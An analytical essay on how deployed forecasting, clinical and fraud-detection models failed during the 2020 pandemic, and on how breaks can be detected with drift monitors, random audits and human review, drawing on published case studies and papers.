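In the spring of 2020, structural breaks affected models in many industries within a few weeks. Several companies, hospitals and grid operators have described what happened. The fuller accounts include the first sign of trouble, who noticed it and what they did next. These cases can't show how well people detect a break that nobody has told them about, because the pandemic was in the news every day. But managers who knew about a lockdown still had to work out which models it had broken, and how badly.

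Some data changed before most governments acted. In late February, COVID-19 products took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Interest in them peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States.

### Electricity demand

Electricity companies could tell almost at once how much worse their forecasts had become. They forecast demand a day ahead to plan production, and they see the true figure as soon as people use the power. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes what happened at EDF, the country's main supplier, where all three authors work. The average error of EDF's main type of model rose from its usual level of about 1%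 to about 5% in the first few weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

The team then designed models that learn faster after a break. A model that always reacts quickly will chase noise in normal times, so one version reacts quickly only when someone supplies the date of the break. If the model tracked nothing but the level of demand, it would update its estimate like this:

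new estimate = old estimate + P / (P + σ²) × (actual demand − forecast)

Here σ² is the variance of ordinary noise and P measures how uncertain the current estimate is. During a long stable period, P becomes small. If P is 1% of σ² and demand is 5,000 megawatts below the forecast, the estimate falls by about 50 megawatts. For the start of the lockdown, the team raised P to about the size of σ², so the same miss would lower the estimate by about 2,500 megawatts.

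Choosing the start date took some judgment, even with a government decree. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but Obst and colleagues used 16 March because people had already changed their behaviour by then.

French forecasters could also have used data from Italy, which locked down earlier, on 9 March. In both countries, the daily pattern of electricity demand came to resemble a normal Saturday's. When the team later adjusted the French model to match the change in Italy, it produced satisfactory forecasts from the first day of the French lockdown. The team used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so someone attempting this in March would probably have done somewhat worse. But the Italian figures were available in time, and using them required only assuming that French households would respond as Italian ones had.

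Forecasters in New England recognised the new pattern from experience. By 23 March, T&D World's *ISO New England Sees COVID-19 Demand Decline, Makes Changes* (2020) had reported that demand was 3% to 5% below what the weather would normally produce. Forecasters at ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, thought the daily curve looked like a snow day's, with a slow start in the morning and more use in the afternoon. Mike Knowland, who managed the forecasting team, explained in ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that the team first estimated demand as if there were no pandemic, then adjusted that figure by what they had observed over the previous days and weeks.

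ISO New England also kept running models trained only on data from before the outbreak, using the weather that actually occurred as input. The gap between their output and real demand showed the size of the break after accounting for weather. A frozen model like this is good for monitoring, though poor for forecasting. A model that keeps learning from recent demand becomes less useful for monitoring as it adapts, because its errors shrink even though the break remains.

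Data from PJM, the grid operator for parts of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, suggest that a forecast can adapt to a structural break well enough to hide much of it. Brewer (2020), in *The Economic Costs of Forecasting Errors in the PJM Interconnection*, matched each hour with past hours that had similar weather and found that demand from 1 March to 7 April was 10.6% lower than expected from the earlier part of the year. Yet the day-ahead forecast's error averaged only 3%, probably because such forecasts usually take recent demand as an input and so had absorbed much of the fall. March 2020 was the forecast's fourth-worst month in six years, and at least two earlier months had been worse without any pandemic. Anyone tracking only the monthly error would have had trouble distinguishing a structural break from a bad month, although the matched comparison showed a clear decline from about 1 March.

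Forecasts were hard to repair even when operators knew about the break. Brewer saw no improvement at PJM in the first week of April. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared forecasts for sample days in April 2020 and April 2019. On the 2020 days, operators in Germany and California still predicted far too much demand, although people there had largely stayed at home for over a month and the operators had already made manual adjustments. Treating every day as a weekend removed part of the error, but far from all of it.

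The damage was still modest compared with other industries. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) concluded that forecast errors across American electricity markets had stayed within a tolerable range, and found that forecasts were more accurate for July 2020 than for July 2019.

### Groceries and restaurant meals

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company whose workers collect orders from supermarkets, uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. In mid-March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and other goods, and the model's predictions became steadily worse. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a metric the company used to evaluate the predictions fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers that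 they needed to retrain the model.

This is the clearest case from 2020 in which an automated measure raised the alarm. Conditions were ideal because Instacart's shoppers mark every item as found or not found, so labels arrive within hours. If the metric is the share of items predicted correctly, a CUSUM set to one false alarm per million items would need only about 34 results to detect a sudden fall of this size. The true number would be larger because the real decline was more gradual and mistakes cluster in particular shops, but Instacart was handling a national surge in grocery orders and would have collected enough results very quickly.

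Repairing the model took much longer. The engineers trained it on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned its settings. In early June the metric was still only about 85%.

Instacart later explained in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* that its models needed many observations before they could adapt, and that retraining them in a crisis was difficult. It therefore added thresholds that staff can adjust without changing the model. Suppose the app normally lists an item when the predicted chance of finding it is at least 60%. During a run on toilet paper, staff could raise the threshold to 90% for that category or for a single chain. The app would list fewer products, leaving out some that were in stock, but customers would receive more of what they ordered. Staff can make this change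 while the model is still adapting, before they know how long the disruption will last.

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, had too few drivers for a surge in orders. Its model predicts orders for each region and half hour so that the company can attract enough drivers. The model had learned that people eat out more from March to May, so it severely underpredicted demand when restrictions closed dining rooms, as Cai (2020) recounts in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*.

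DoorDash had a simple measure of this failure, the share of the time that forecasts exceeded actual demand. The company deliberately sets its forecasts high or low by a chosen amount, so this share should stay within a target range. It calculates the share every day, giving more weight to busy regions and hours. If forecasts should be too high 60% of the time but are too high only 20% of the time, something has changed. Cai doesn't say who first saw the measure leave its range, how soon, or whether staff corrected forecasts by hand in the meantime.

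The old model then partly recovered on its own because its inputs included demand from recent days, but DoorDash retrained it anyway. In a three-week test, the new version stayed within the target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. Some of the gain came from giving the model the day of the week and the time until the next meal in a more usable form, which would have helped in any year. By mid-September, DoorDash had moved half of its predictions to the new model.

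The engineers got better forecasts by training on a full year of data instead of eight weeks, even though the old patterns had held for most of that year. They had also expected forecasts to improve if they gave less weight to data from before the pandemic, or from its volatile first weeks, and they tried removing holidays and some of the inputs that described past demand. None of these other changes helped, and some made the forecasts worse.

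Instacart and DoorDash therefore changed their training data in opposite directions, and each reported better results. Timing may explain the difference, since Instacart shortened its window while shopping habits were changing daily, and DoorDash lengthened its window after demand had become more predictable and there was time for experiments. The products may also matter, because the contents of a shelf depend on the last delivery, while dinner orders follow a weekly rhythm that continued through the lockdown. DoorDash's result is better supported because Cai compared the alternatives, while Vanian reports no test of the ten-day window against a longer one.

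Both companies' own articles end with job openings for engineers. A firm recruiting this way has much more reason to describe a failure it caught and fixed than one it missed.

### Planners in place of models

In *Post-script*, an update to their review of retail forecasting, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) write that retail planners' judgment inevitably took over from models for many products early in the pandemic. The main difficulty was interpreting the new sales figures. A shop records zero sales of toilet paper when it is closed or has run out, so the figure doesn't measure demand.

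Even when sales did reflect demand, forecasters had to judge which changes would last. Promotions on staples such as olive oil produced enormous increases in sales, probably because people were hoarding, and Fildes, Kolassa and Ma thought these unlikely to recur. Demand for face masks and hand sanitizer, however, seemed likely to stay higher for years. Breaks also appeared in sales of products with no obvious connection to a virus, such as jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes. A planner who understood lockdowns might not have thought to check the forecast for cat litter boxes, but a monitor that tracked every product's errors would have flagged it.

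Analytics directors interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* said that companies had also put their demand-forecasting models on hold, using moving averages or the previous day's shipments instead. One manager said that the company's automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". A consumer-goods company eventually used models it had built for hurricanes. As with the snow days in New England and the Saturdays in France, a person guessed which past event the new one most resembled.

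Other firms kept their models running and watched them more closely. Lydia Hassell of the clothing maker Hanesbrands oversaw more than 100,000 demand models, using reports that listed unusual results. The company normally produced these reports monthly, but in 2020 it began producing them at least weekly. A monthly report can delay detection by up to a month, however good its statistics are, so reporting more often may have shortened the delay more than a better detection method would have. But Hanesbrands made this change after people knew about the pandemic, and it would have kept reporting monthly during a less obvious break.

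No published evidence shows whether planners' forecasts in these months were better than those of the models they replaced. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma found no research on the pandemic's effects at the level of individual retailers, and suggest that company forecasters were too busy to work with academics. They also warn against abandoning models too soon. A product's seasonal sales pattern may survive a break that changes its overall level, and a planner who discards the model then loses information that is still correct. Few firms had any formal way to combine planners' forecasts with those of the models.

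### Sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The alerts come from a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more raises an alert. Nurses were the first to report a problem. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the head of the hospital's clinical AI committee said they reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable".

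Wong and colleagues later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, aligning the weeks by each one's first COVID-19 case. The figures are daily averages for all the hospitals combined.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
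| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right that alerts had risen. The daily total was 43% higher in the three weeks after the first case than in the three weeks before, even though there were 35% fewer patients.

A simple automated count might have given a slightly earlier warning, depending on what it counted. The share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case and the week of the case. It rose to 10.6% the following week and 15.2% the week after, so a weekly check on the share would have shown a clear change by about three weeks after the first case at the latest. A check on the total would have shown no change in the first of those weeks, because the number of patients was falling as fast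 as the alert rate was rising. A single hospital's figures would also be noisier than those for all 24. Michigan's pause is the date of the response, so the nurses must have noticed before then.

A higher alert count does not by itself mean that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients who disappeared from the daily count would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Cancellations alone therefore could not have raised the share to 21%, and they could not have raised the total number of alerts. But the new patients were also much sicker. More than a quarter of people admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave later needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

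If so, this was a covariate shift, and a given score still meant the same risk. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* instead describes the alerts as spurious and argues that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. This is an informed opinion, since one of its contributors chaired the committee that switched the model off and also worked on the 24-hospital study. But the letter presents no measurements of accuracy, and Wong and colleagues made none.

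Pausing the alerts could have been reasonable under either diagnosis. Hospital procedures for responding to a sepsis alert are mostly designed for bacterial infections, and a ward can handle only so many alerts, whether or not they are correct. Any harm from the pause is unknown because nobody has reported how many sepsis cases at Michigan the model would have caught in the weeks that followed.

The nurses apparently noticed the problem in less than a month, while many of them were working under extreme strain. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) dates the discovery to "months into the pandemic", which makes them seem much slower than they were.

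### A model that missed dying patients

A cancer model in Pennsylvania failed in the other direction. It estimates each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days from the previous six months of records. If the risk is at least 10%, it prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for end-of-life care.

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the model identified 59% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it identified 42%. The share of appointments marked high-risk fell from about 35% to 28%, although the patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate hardly changed.

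The patients were about as ill as before, but the hospital was recording less about them. The share of appointments that followed a period with no laboratory tests rose from 18% before the pandemic to 24% in late 2020. Telephone and video appointments rose from almost none to 26%. In the later period, patients with no recent tests received an average risk score of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with tests. Some of the untested patients were healthier, but the model was trained on data from a time when a patient without tests was usually doing well. In 2020, a patient without tests might have been very ill and afraid to visit a hospital.

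Missing tests probably explain only part of the fall in scores. If six more patients in every hundred moved from the tested group to the untested one, the average score would drop by about 0.8 percentage points. Parikh and colleagues report a drop of 2.2 points and acknowledge there may have been other causes they could not measure.

Doctors had little chance of noticing the model's errors. Without a prompt, an appointment seemed ordinary, and the doctor would learn that the model was wrong only if the patient died months later and someone looked up the old score. An error tracker would also have been slow, because the follow-up period for a patient seen on 1 June did not end until late November. The scores were already returning to normal by the end of 2020, more than a year before the study appeared in March 2022.

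A monitor that tracked the model's output would have avoided that wait. The clinics had more than 2,000 appointments a week, so chance alone would move the weekly share of high-risk appointments by only about one percentage point. A drop of nearly seven points would have stood out within a week or two. The drop would not have revealed its cause, since a lower share of high-risk patients could also have been good news, but it would have given someone a reason to investigate.

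The choice of measure matters as much as the timing. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC, which measures discrimination, would have concluded that the model was fine. The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that the model's calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Discrimination depends only on how the scores rank patients. If every patient's score fell by a third, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but a patient who had scored 12% would now score 8% and the doctor would get no prompt.

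*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports a similar gap between measures for models that predict deaths after surgery at one hospital. During the first wave, the AUROC of the main type of model hardly changed, but the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms became much worse. Only about 1% of surgical patients die in hospital, so a model can rank nearly everyone correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The size of the decline is uncertain because the first wave provided few patients.

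### Loud and silent failures

People noticed quickly when a failure interrupted someone's work. For example, a nurse has to go to the bedside for an unnecessary alert, and a shopper has to search the shelves for missing eggs. When a failure meant that something did not happen, as with the cancer model, nobody is known to have noticed at the time.

| System | When a mistake becomes visible | Who meets it | First known response |
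|---|---|---|---|
| French electricity forecasts | The same day | Grid operators | Experts corrected forecasts in the first weeks |
| Instacart's stock predictions | When the shopper reaches the shelf | Shoppers and customers | Engineers retrained the model that spring |
| Michigan's sepsis alerts | Within hours, if the alert was unnecessary | Nurses | The hospital paused alerts after three to four weeks |
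| Cancer-mortality predictions | Up to 180 days later | Patients, who don't know a prompt was missing | Researchers measured the failure in a 2022 study |

The pattern suggests that a monitor helps most where a failure disturbs nobody, which is also where a firm feels the least pressure to pay for one. It does not show that people are better than monitors at detecting obvious failures, because Instacart's metric and the electricity forecasters' live figures were automated measures that people were watching.

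Surveys could in principle find failures that firms didn't choose to publicise. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the results of a survey that the Bank of England carried out in August 2020. About 35% of banks, or about nine of the 26 in the sample, said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The 17 British and nine foreign banks in the sample together held about 88% of UK bank assets. The results exclude six insurers because they were too few to represent their sector.

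The survey was voluntary and asked banks only whether the effect on model performance was positive or negative, and small or large. It did not ask which models had got worse, by how much, or who had noticed and when. Banks could also report only what they had measured, and five months after the lockdown began, they had few outcomes for loans made under the new conditions. Many struggling borrowers had not yet defaulted because they had permission to postpone their mortgage payments. Some of the banks that reported no harm may therefore have had a model that was failing without any sign of it.

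The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring instead of one-off tests. Testing before launch helped at least once, when American Express postponed a new fraud model because trials showed it would raise too many alerts. After launch, a model is tested this way only if someone decides to repeat the trial.

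Some silent failures began well before the pandemic, with no major news event to prompt a check. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a national model to identify veterans at high risk of hospital admission or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* separated changes before 2020 from those during the first part of the pandemic. Ravi Parikh told the HMP Global Learning Network that the proportion of flagged veterans who were actually hospitalized or died fell by 4% over five years. That decline amounted to about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. Each one looked to a clinician like any other high-risk patient, and no single clinician would have seen enough of them to notice the increase.

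## Fraud detection

Customers find out immediately when a fraud model wrongly declines a purchase, but a thief's purchase that the model approves may go unnoticed until the cardholder reads a statement. Thieves look for purchases that the model will approve and change their methods when it stops approving them.

### From transaction to label

A fraud model scores each transaction by how likely it is to be fraudulent. The system usually approves low-scoring transactions, blocks high-scoring ones and sends those in between to an analyst (Deng, 2026, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*).

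People can check very few transactions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) studied 12 million card transactions from the payment company Worldline, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Costs and staffing limited the system to 100 alerts a day. For each alert, investigators contacted the cardholder and recorded whether the transaction was genuine.

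Most other labels depend on customers noticing a strange charge and disputing it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the wait for these labels the blind period and simulates waits of 30 to 180 days.

To cope with the delay, the Worldline system averages two models. One learns from transactions old enough for their labels to be settled, and the other learns from the investigators' latest answers:

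score = w × (score from old labels) + (1 − w) × (score from recent answers)

The second model can learn a new fraud tactic within days, but only if some transactions that use it have already scored high enough to raise alerts.

### What investigators and error trackers miss

If thieves discover a kind of purchase that the model scores as low risk, investigators may never see those purchases. An error tracker will count these frauds only after customers dispute them.

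Blocking a transaction also removes evidence of whether it was fraudulent. Tax and colleagues point out that a card issuer can't later report a fraud that the system prevented. The firm may therefore never learn whether a block was correct, unless an honest customer complains.

Investigators' success rate can improve while the model misses more frauds. This happens if, for example, a model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest transactions, and both rates stay the same while fraud doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% of transactions.

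| Per million transactions | Before | After fraud doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Honest transactions flagged | 9,980 | 9,960 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 14% | 24% |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 800 |

To an investigator, the model seems to have become much better. To a customer, the chance of an undetected fraud has doubled.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, avoid this confusion by tracking recall and specificity (the share of honest transactions the model doesn't flag). Neither measure changes in the example. In tests on artificial streams and four real datasets, their monitor raised no extra false alarms when only the frequency of each class changed, while monitors of the overall error rate did. But a firm can't calculate recall until it knows how many frauds it missed.

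### New tactics and new habits

Tax and colleagues distinguish adversarial drift, in which fraudsters adapt to the system's decisions, from natural drift, in which honest customers change their behaviour. Adversarial drift tends to make a model miss fraud without any visible sign of failure, while natural drift often makes it flag honest customers, whose complaints draw attention to the errors.

In 2020 both kinds happened together. Kahn (2020), in *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them*, interviewed Pedro Bizarro, a co-founder of the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Bizarro said thieves had often used stolen card numbers to buy expensive goods such as airline tickets, some of which were no longer available. They were now buying groceries and other everyday items, which he called "sugar and rice" fraud. These purchases were less likely to stand out, especially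 when honest customers were stockpiling food. An input monitor could have detected the surge in grocery shopping, but could not have measured how much of it was theft.

An opponent can also target the people who respond to alarms. Michal Pechoucek, of the security company Avast, told Kahn that hackers may trigger false alarms before an attack so that analysts learn to ignore alarms. This would exploit the cry-wolf effect, although Kahn's article gives no example of anyone doing it.

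### American Express and Featurespace

American Express was almost ready to release a new fraud model, Gen X, when the pandemic began. According to Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021), the model used more than 1,000 decision trees, and the team expected to finish the rollout by March 2020. Before release, the team tested the model on different scenarios, and New America reports that these tests showed it would raise far too many alerts under the new spending patterns.

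While the company rebuilt the model, it kept the old one running. Fraud-risk teams watched for disruptions and manually overrode the old model for certain types of transactions that it would probably have flagged. They could do this because they knew about the lockdowns and could guess which legitimate purchases would look unusual, such as a large online order from someone who had always shopped in person.

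Gen X reached 10% of cardholders in mid-November and all 112 million cards in January 2021. The rollout should have taken about three months but took nearly a year, though the delay doesn't measure how hard the model was to repair. Team members told Tech Brew that their cloud provider was short of capacity, so testing a single idea could take up to a month. The team also added features that let it analyse customers' responses to fraud alerts faster, which made some labels available sooner.

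After the launch, Claire Carnero, a director in fraud risk management, relied on the telephone teams to pass on customers' complaints. She heard of no major problems in the first two weeks. That was good evidence that the model was not blocking too many honest customers, but weak evidence about missed fraud, because many victims would not yet have noticed it.

The fraud-detection company Featurespace had much less trouble, according to its founder, David Excell. In *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), he said that people were still using Amazon and Netflix as before, but were making fewer of the expensive purchases and visits to new places that usually raise suspicion. Engineers had to adjust the system only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. The newsletter The Batch later wrote that Featurespace had "revamped"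 its behaviour models, which makes the change sound larger than Excell described.

Ajay Bhalla of Mastercard likewise told Kahn that people had moved online without greatly changing what they bought, which brands they chose or how much they spent. He said systems that could compare a card number with the delivery address, device and other details could easily cope. But neither company gave false alarm rates or figures for missed fraud, and both had a commercial reason to say their systems had held up. It is therefore unclear from their accounts whether their models were more robust than American Express's or their customers had simply changed less.

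### Drift detectors with late labels

A drift detector that helps when labels are immediate can do harm when they are late. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Machine Learning (In) Security* with malware detection, which, like fraud detection, involves adversaries and late labels. They used AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, to test a classifier that updates its decision trees as labels arrive. One version also used the drift detector ADWIN to determine when to discard old learning.

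ADWIN greatly improved malware detection when labels were available immediately. When labels arrived a day late, both versions did worse, but the one without ADWIN did better overall. The precision of the version with ADWIN halved. Ceschin and colleagues explain that by the time the detector signals a change, the classifier is learning from labels that are already out of date.

A one-day delay is also optimistic, since Ceschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most new threats. But their experiment measured how well the classifier worked, not how soon ADWIN detected a change, so it is better evidence against automatically rebuilding a model after every late alarm than against having the alarm.

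More data doesn't remove this delay. Bizarro told Kahn that five days of data from a large national bank contain tens of millions of transactions, enough to train a good model. That may be enough to learn honest customers' new habits, since nearly all transactions are genuine. But after five days, customers would not yet have disputed many of the frauds, so those frauds would count as genuine in the training data.

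Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities as provisional labels until the true labels arrive. If the model gives each of 1,000 unlabeled transactions a 2% chance of being fraudulent, they count 20 frauds. On real datasets, this method produced accurate estimates of recall in some settings, but only partly corrected estimates of precision, specificity and F1.

The method's weakness is that it relies on the model's probabilities being right. If thieves find a type of purchase that the model scores at 0.1%, and soon 5% of such purchases are fraudulent, the method would estimate one fraud per 1,000 of them instead of 50. It therefore works worst against a new tactic designed to get low scores.

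### Monitoring during the blind period

Other monitors use proxies, measures available before the labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested three: changes in the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty. It used 590,540 real online transactions from the public IEEE-CIS dataset, which covered 182 days and had a fraud rate of 3.5%. A simple model learned from the first 30-day window, and the proxies monitored it over the other five.

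A common proxy is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts values into bins and compares each bin's original share, e, with its current share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the online share of a bank's card purchases rises from half to three-quarters, the PSI is about 0.27. Firms often raise an alarm at 0.2 or 0.25.

To simulate drift, the study added random noise to three inputs in one test and also changed some labels in another. The combined proxy score detected the drift in all five windows of both tests. A third test left the inputs unchanged but relabelled a growing share of frauds as honest, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The proxies detected nothing in any window because they cannot detect drift when the inputs don't change.

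The perfect result for input changes may not hold for smaller shifts, because the noise pushed the PSI to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the alarm threshold. The study also counted a detection when the score differed from the score for the same window without noise, a comparison a bank cannot make because it has no undisturbed copy of this month's transactions.

Real data can change so much that a monitor raises alarms constantly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) applied similar monitors to about 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. These are credit data rather than fraud data, but the labels arrive even later, after 12 to 36 months. A model trained on loans from 2008 stayed unchanged through 2018.

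Two of the four monitors were already signalling in 2009, and all four signalled every year from 2012 onwards. When Solozobov artificially damaged the inputs in those later years, the combined alarm could not go any higher. The underlying PSI values still rose, but distinguishing the damaged inputs required an undamaged copy of the data. Changing up to a quarter of the loan outcomes, without changing the inputs, had no effect on any monitor.

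Solozobov describes the unchanged model as a stress test. A lender that regularly retrained its model and reset the baseline would get fewer alarms. But a manager whose alarm has sounded for seven years has no reason to think today's alarm means anything new. The monitors also gave the same readings for noise alone as for noise combined with changed outcomes, so a manager couldn't use them to tell whether a shift was harmful.

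### Checking transactions that nobody flagged

A firm can find out what its model misses by investigating a random sample of the transactions it approves. This reduces the selection problem, because the sample includes frauds with low scores, and the delay, because investigators can often contact a cardholder long before a dispute would arrive.

Most random checks find no fraud. At Worldline's fraud rate, 100 a day would find about one case every five days. Carcillo and colleagues say that no real fraud operation could practically choose all its checks at random, because investigators would catch so little in the meantime. They describe reserving part of the daily 100 for exploration instead. They also cite research showing that a firm can miss drift far from the cases it usually checks, and that random sampling is better at finding it.

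Deng goes further and allows automatic approval only when recent random checks support it. The rule is roughly:

highest plausible fraud rate in the checks + (assumed daily rise × average age of the checks) ≤ limit

In one example from the IEEE-CIS data, 6,643 checks found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. Allowing for chance, the rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.906%. This was below the 2% limit, so the rule allowed the system to approve low-scoring transactions automatically, on the assumption that the fraud rate was not rising.

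However, the checks were 15.21 days old on average. If the manager had assumed the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the rule would have added 0.76 points and prevented automatic handling. Across the IEEE-CIS test period, that assumption reduced the share of transactions handled automatically from 84.4% to 5.4%.

The assumption about the rise in fraud matters so much because checks cover past transactions, and thieves may since have changed tactics. Deng simulated cases in which fraud had risen just above the limit. With the correct assumption, the rule wrongly allowed automation at most 4.06% of the time. With an assumption of no rise, it did so up to 99.96% of the time. Random checks therefore can't protect a firm from a sudden attack that begins after the latest results.

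Checking more transactions at random sometimes reduced the total human workload. With labels three days late, people reviewed 23.2% of all transactions when 10% were checked at random. Checking only 5% raised this to 27.0% because the system had too little evidence to automate as many decisions, while checking 30% raised it to 37.6% because the checks themselves took so much time. Even 23.2% would be impossible for a company that can investigate only 100 alerts a day among millions of transactions.

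Deng also used the ULB dataset, which covers two days of European card transactions, and Elliptic++, a dataset of blockchain transactions. On the blockchain data, with 20% of transactions checked, automation fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% when labels were seven time steps late. All the checks were simulated using labels already in the datasets. Real investigators would make some mistakes, and some cardholders would not answer.

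Deng had specified in advance that the system should stop automating decisions when the assumed rise reached 10% of the limit per month. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank-account applications, the system still automated about 99% of decisions at that rate. A firm therefore can't copy another firm's safety margin and expect the same effect.

### How many checks reveal a doubling

Suppose a firm wants to know whether missed fraud has doubled. It checks enough approved transactions to expect ten frauds at the normal rate, and raises an alarm if it finds 16 or more. If the rate has not changed, about 5% of such batches will produce a false alarm. If it has doubled, the firm will find 20 frauds on average and has about an 84% chance of raising the alarm.

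The number of checks is ten divided by the normal rate of missed fraud. The table uses the rates among automatically approved transactions in Deng's main tests.

| Dataset | Normal rate of missed fraud | Checks needed | Time at 100 checks a day | Time at 10 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic++ | 1.93% | 520 | 5 days | 52 days |
| IEEE-CIS | 1.38% | 720 | 7 days | 72 days |
| ULB | 0.013% | 75,000 | 2 years | 20 years |

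Random checks are therefore a practical way to detect a doubling in missed fraud when such fraud is fairly common, but useless when it is very rare. In the ULB case, customers' disputes would reveal the change long before the checks did, even if the disputes took six months to arrive.

These figures also depend on accepting frequent false alarms. At 100 checks a day, the IEEE-CIS test would raise one about every 145 days. For one false alarm per 1,000 days, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 2,100 checks, or three weeks.

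Knowing where to look can greatly reduce the work. Suppose missed fraud in the ULB case doubles because of a new tactic that affects only 1% of transactions, such as online grocery orders above a certain value. Within that group, the fraud rate rises from 0.013% to about 1.35%. An investigator who checks about 220 transactions in the group has a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud, compared with 3% if nothing has changed. With a good tip, the investigator could therefore confirm the new tactic in a little over two days instead of two years.

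A firm without a tip could divide its transactions into 100 such groups and check 220 in each. That would take 22,000 checks and probably produce about three false alarms. The investigator's advantage comes from knowing which group to examine first, so it disappears if the tip is wrong.

### Investigators against monitors

None of these studies timed investigators and monitors on the same new fraud pattern, and there may be no published comparison. The nearest evidence is a review of research and practice, *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021), which reports that banks mostly adapt their systems by hand. A specialist refines a rule after discovering a new method of fraud at their own bank or at a competitor, or after examining the model's overall performance.

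News from a competitor could let a specialist prepare for a tactic before it appears in the bank's own data. But the review gives no detection delays, so it doesn't show whether specialists notice new fraud sooner than automated monitors. Banks may depend on specialists only because they built their systems that way.

People in the industry often say that human judgment is essential. Santander's head of payments strategy told FF News that the bank had always needed human intuition to guide its fraud models. Martin Rehak, whose company Resistant AI sells software designed to work with fraud analysts, told Kahn that human review is essential when a false alarm is costly. These claims are plausible, but neither source gave figures for how many new patterns analysts found first or how many false leads they followed.

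American Express has given a more specific example from October 2019, when its model was declining cards at a popular American music festival. According to Tech Brew, the fraud team in India worked out the cause in about an hour by tossing a stress ball around and asking whoever caught it for an idea. The team considered possibilities that a drift monitor would not normally identify, such as a shop opening a temporary stall at the festival. The hour covers only diagnosis, and Tech Brew doesn't report how long the model had been declining cards before the team heard about it.

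A bank could use its own records to measure how well its investigators and its monitor detect new fraud patterns. Disputed payments would show, in hindsight, when a pattern began. Case notes would show when an investigator first suspected it, and the monitor's log would show its first alarm. The bank would also need notes on suspicions that proved unfounded.

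## How to divide the work of flagging a break

Teams that run deployed models already split this work between software and people. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines how they do so, using seven focus groups. The 37 participants, most of them data scientists and engineers, worked at six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce.

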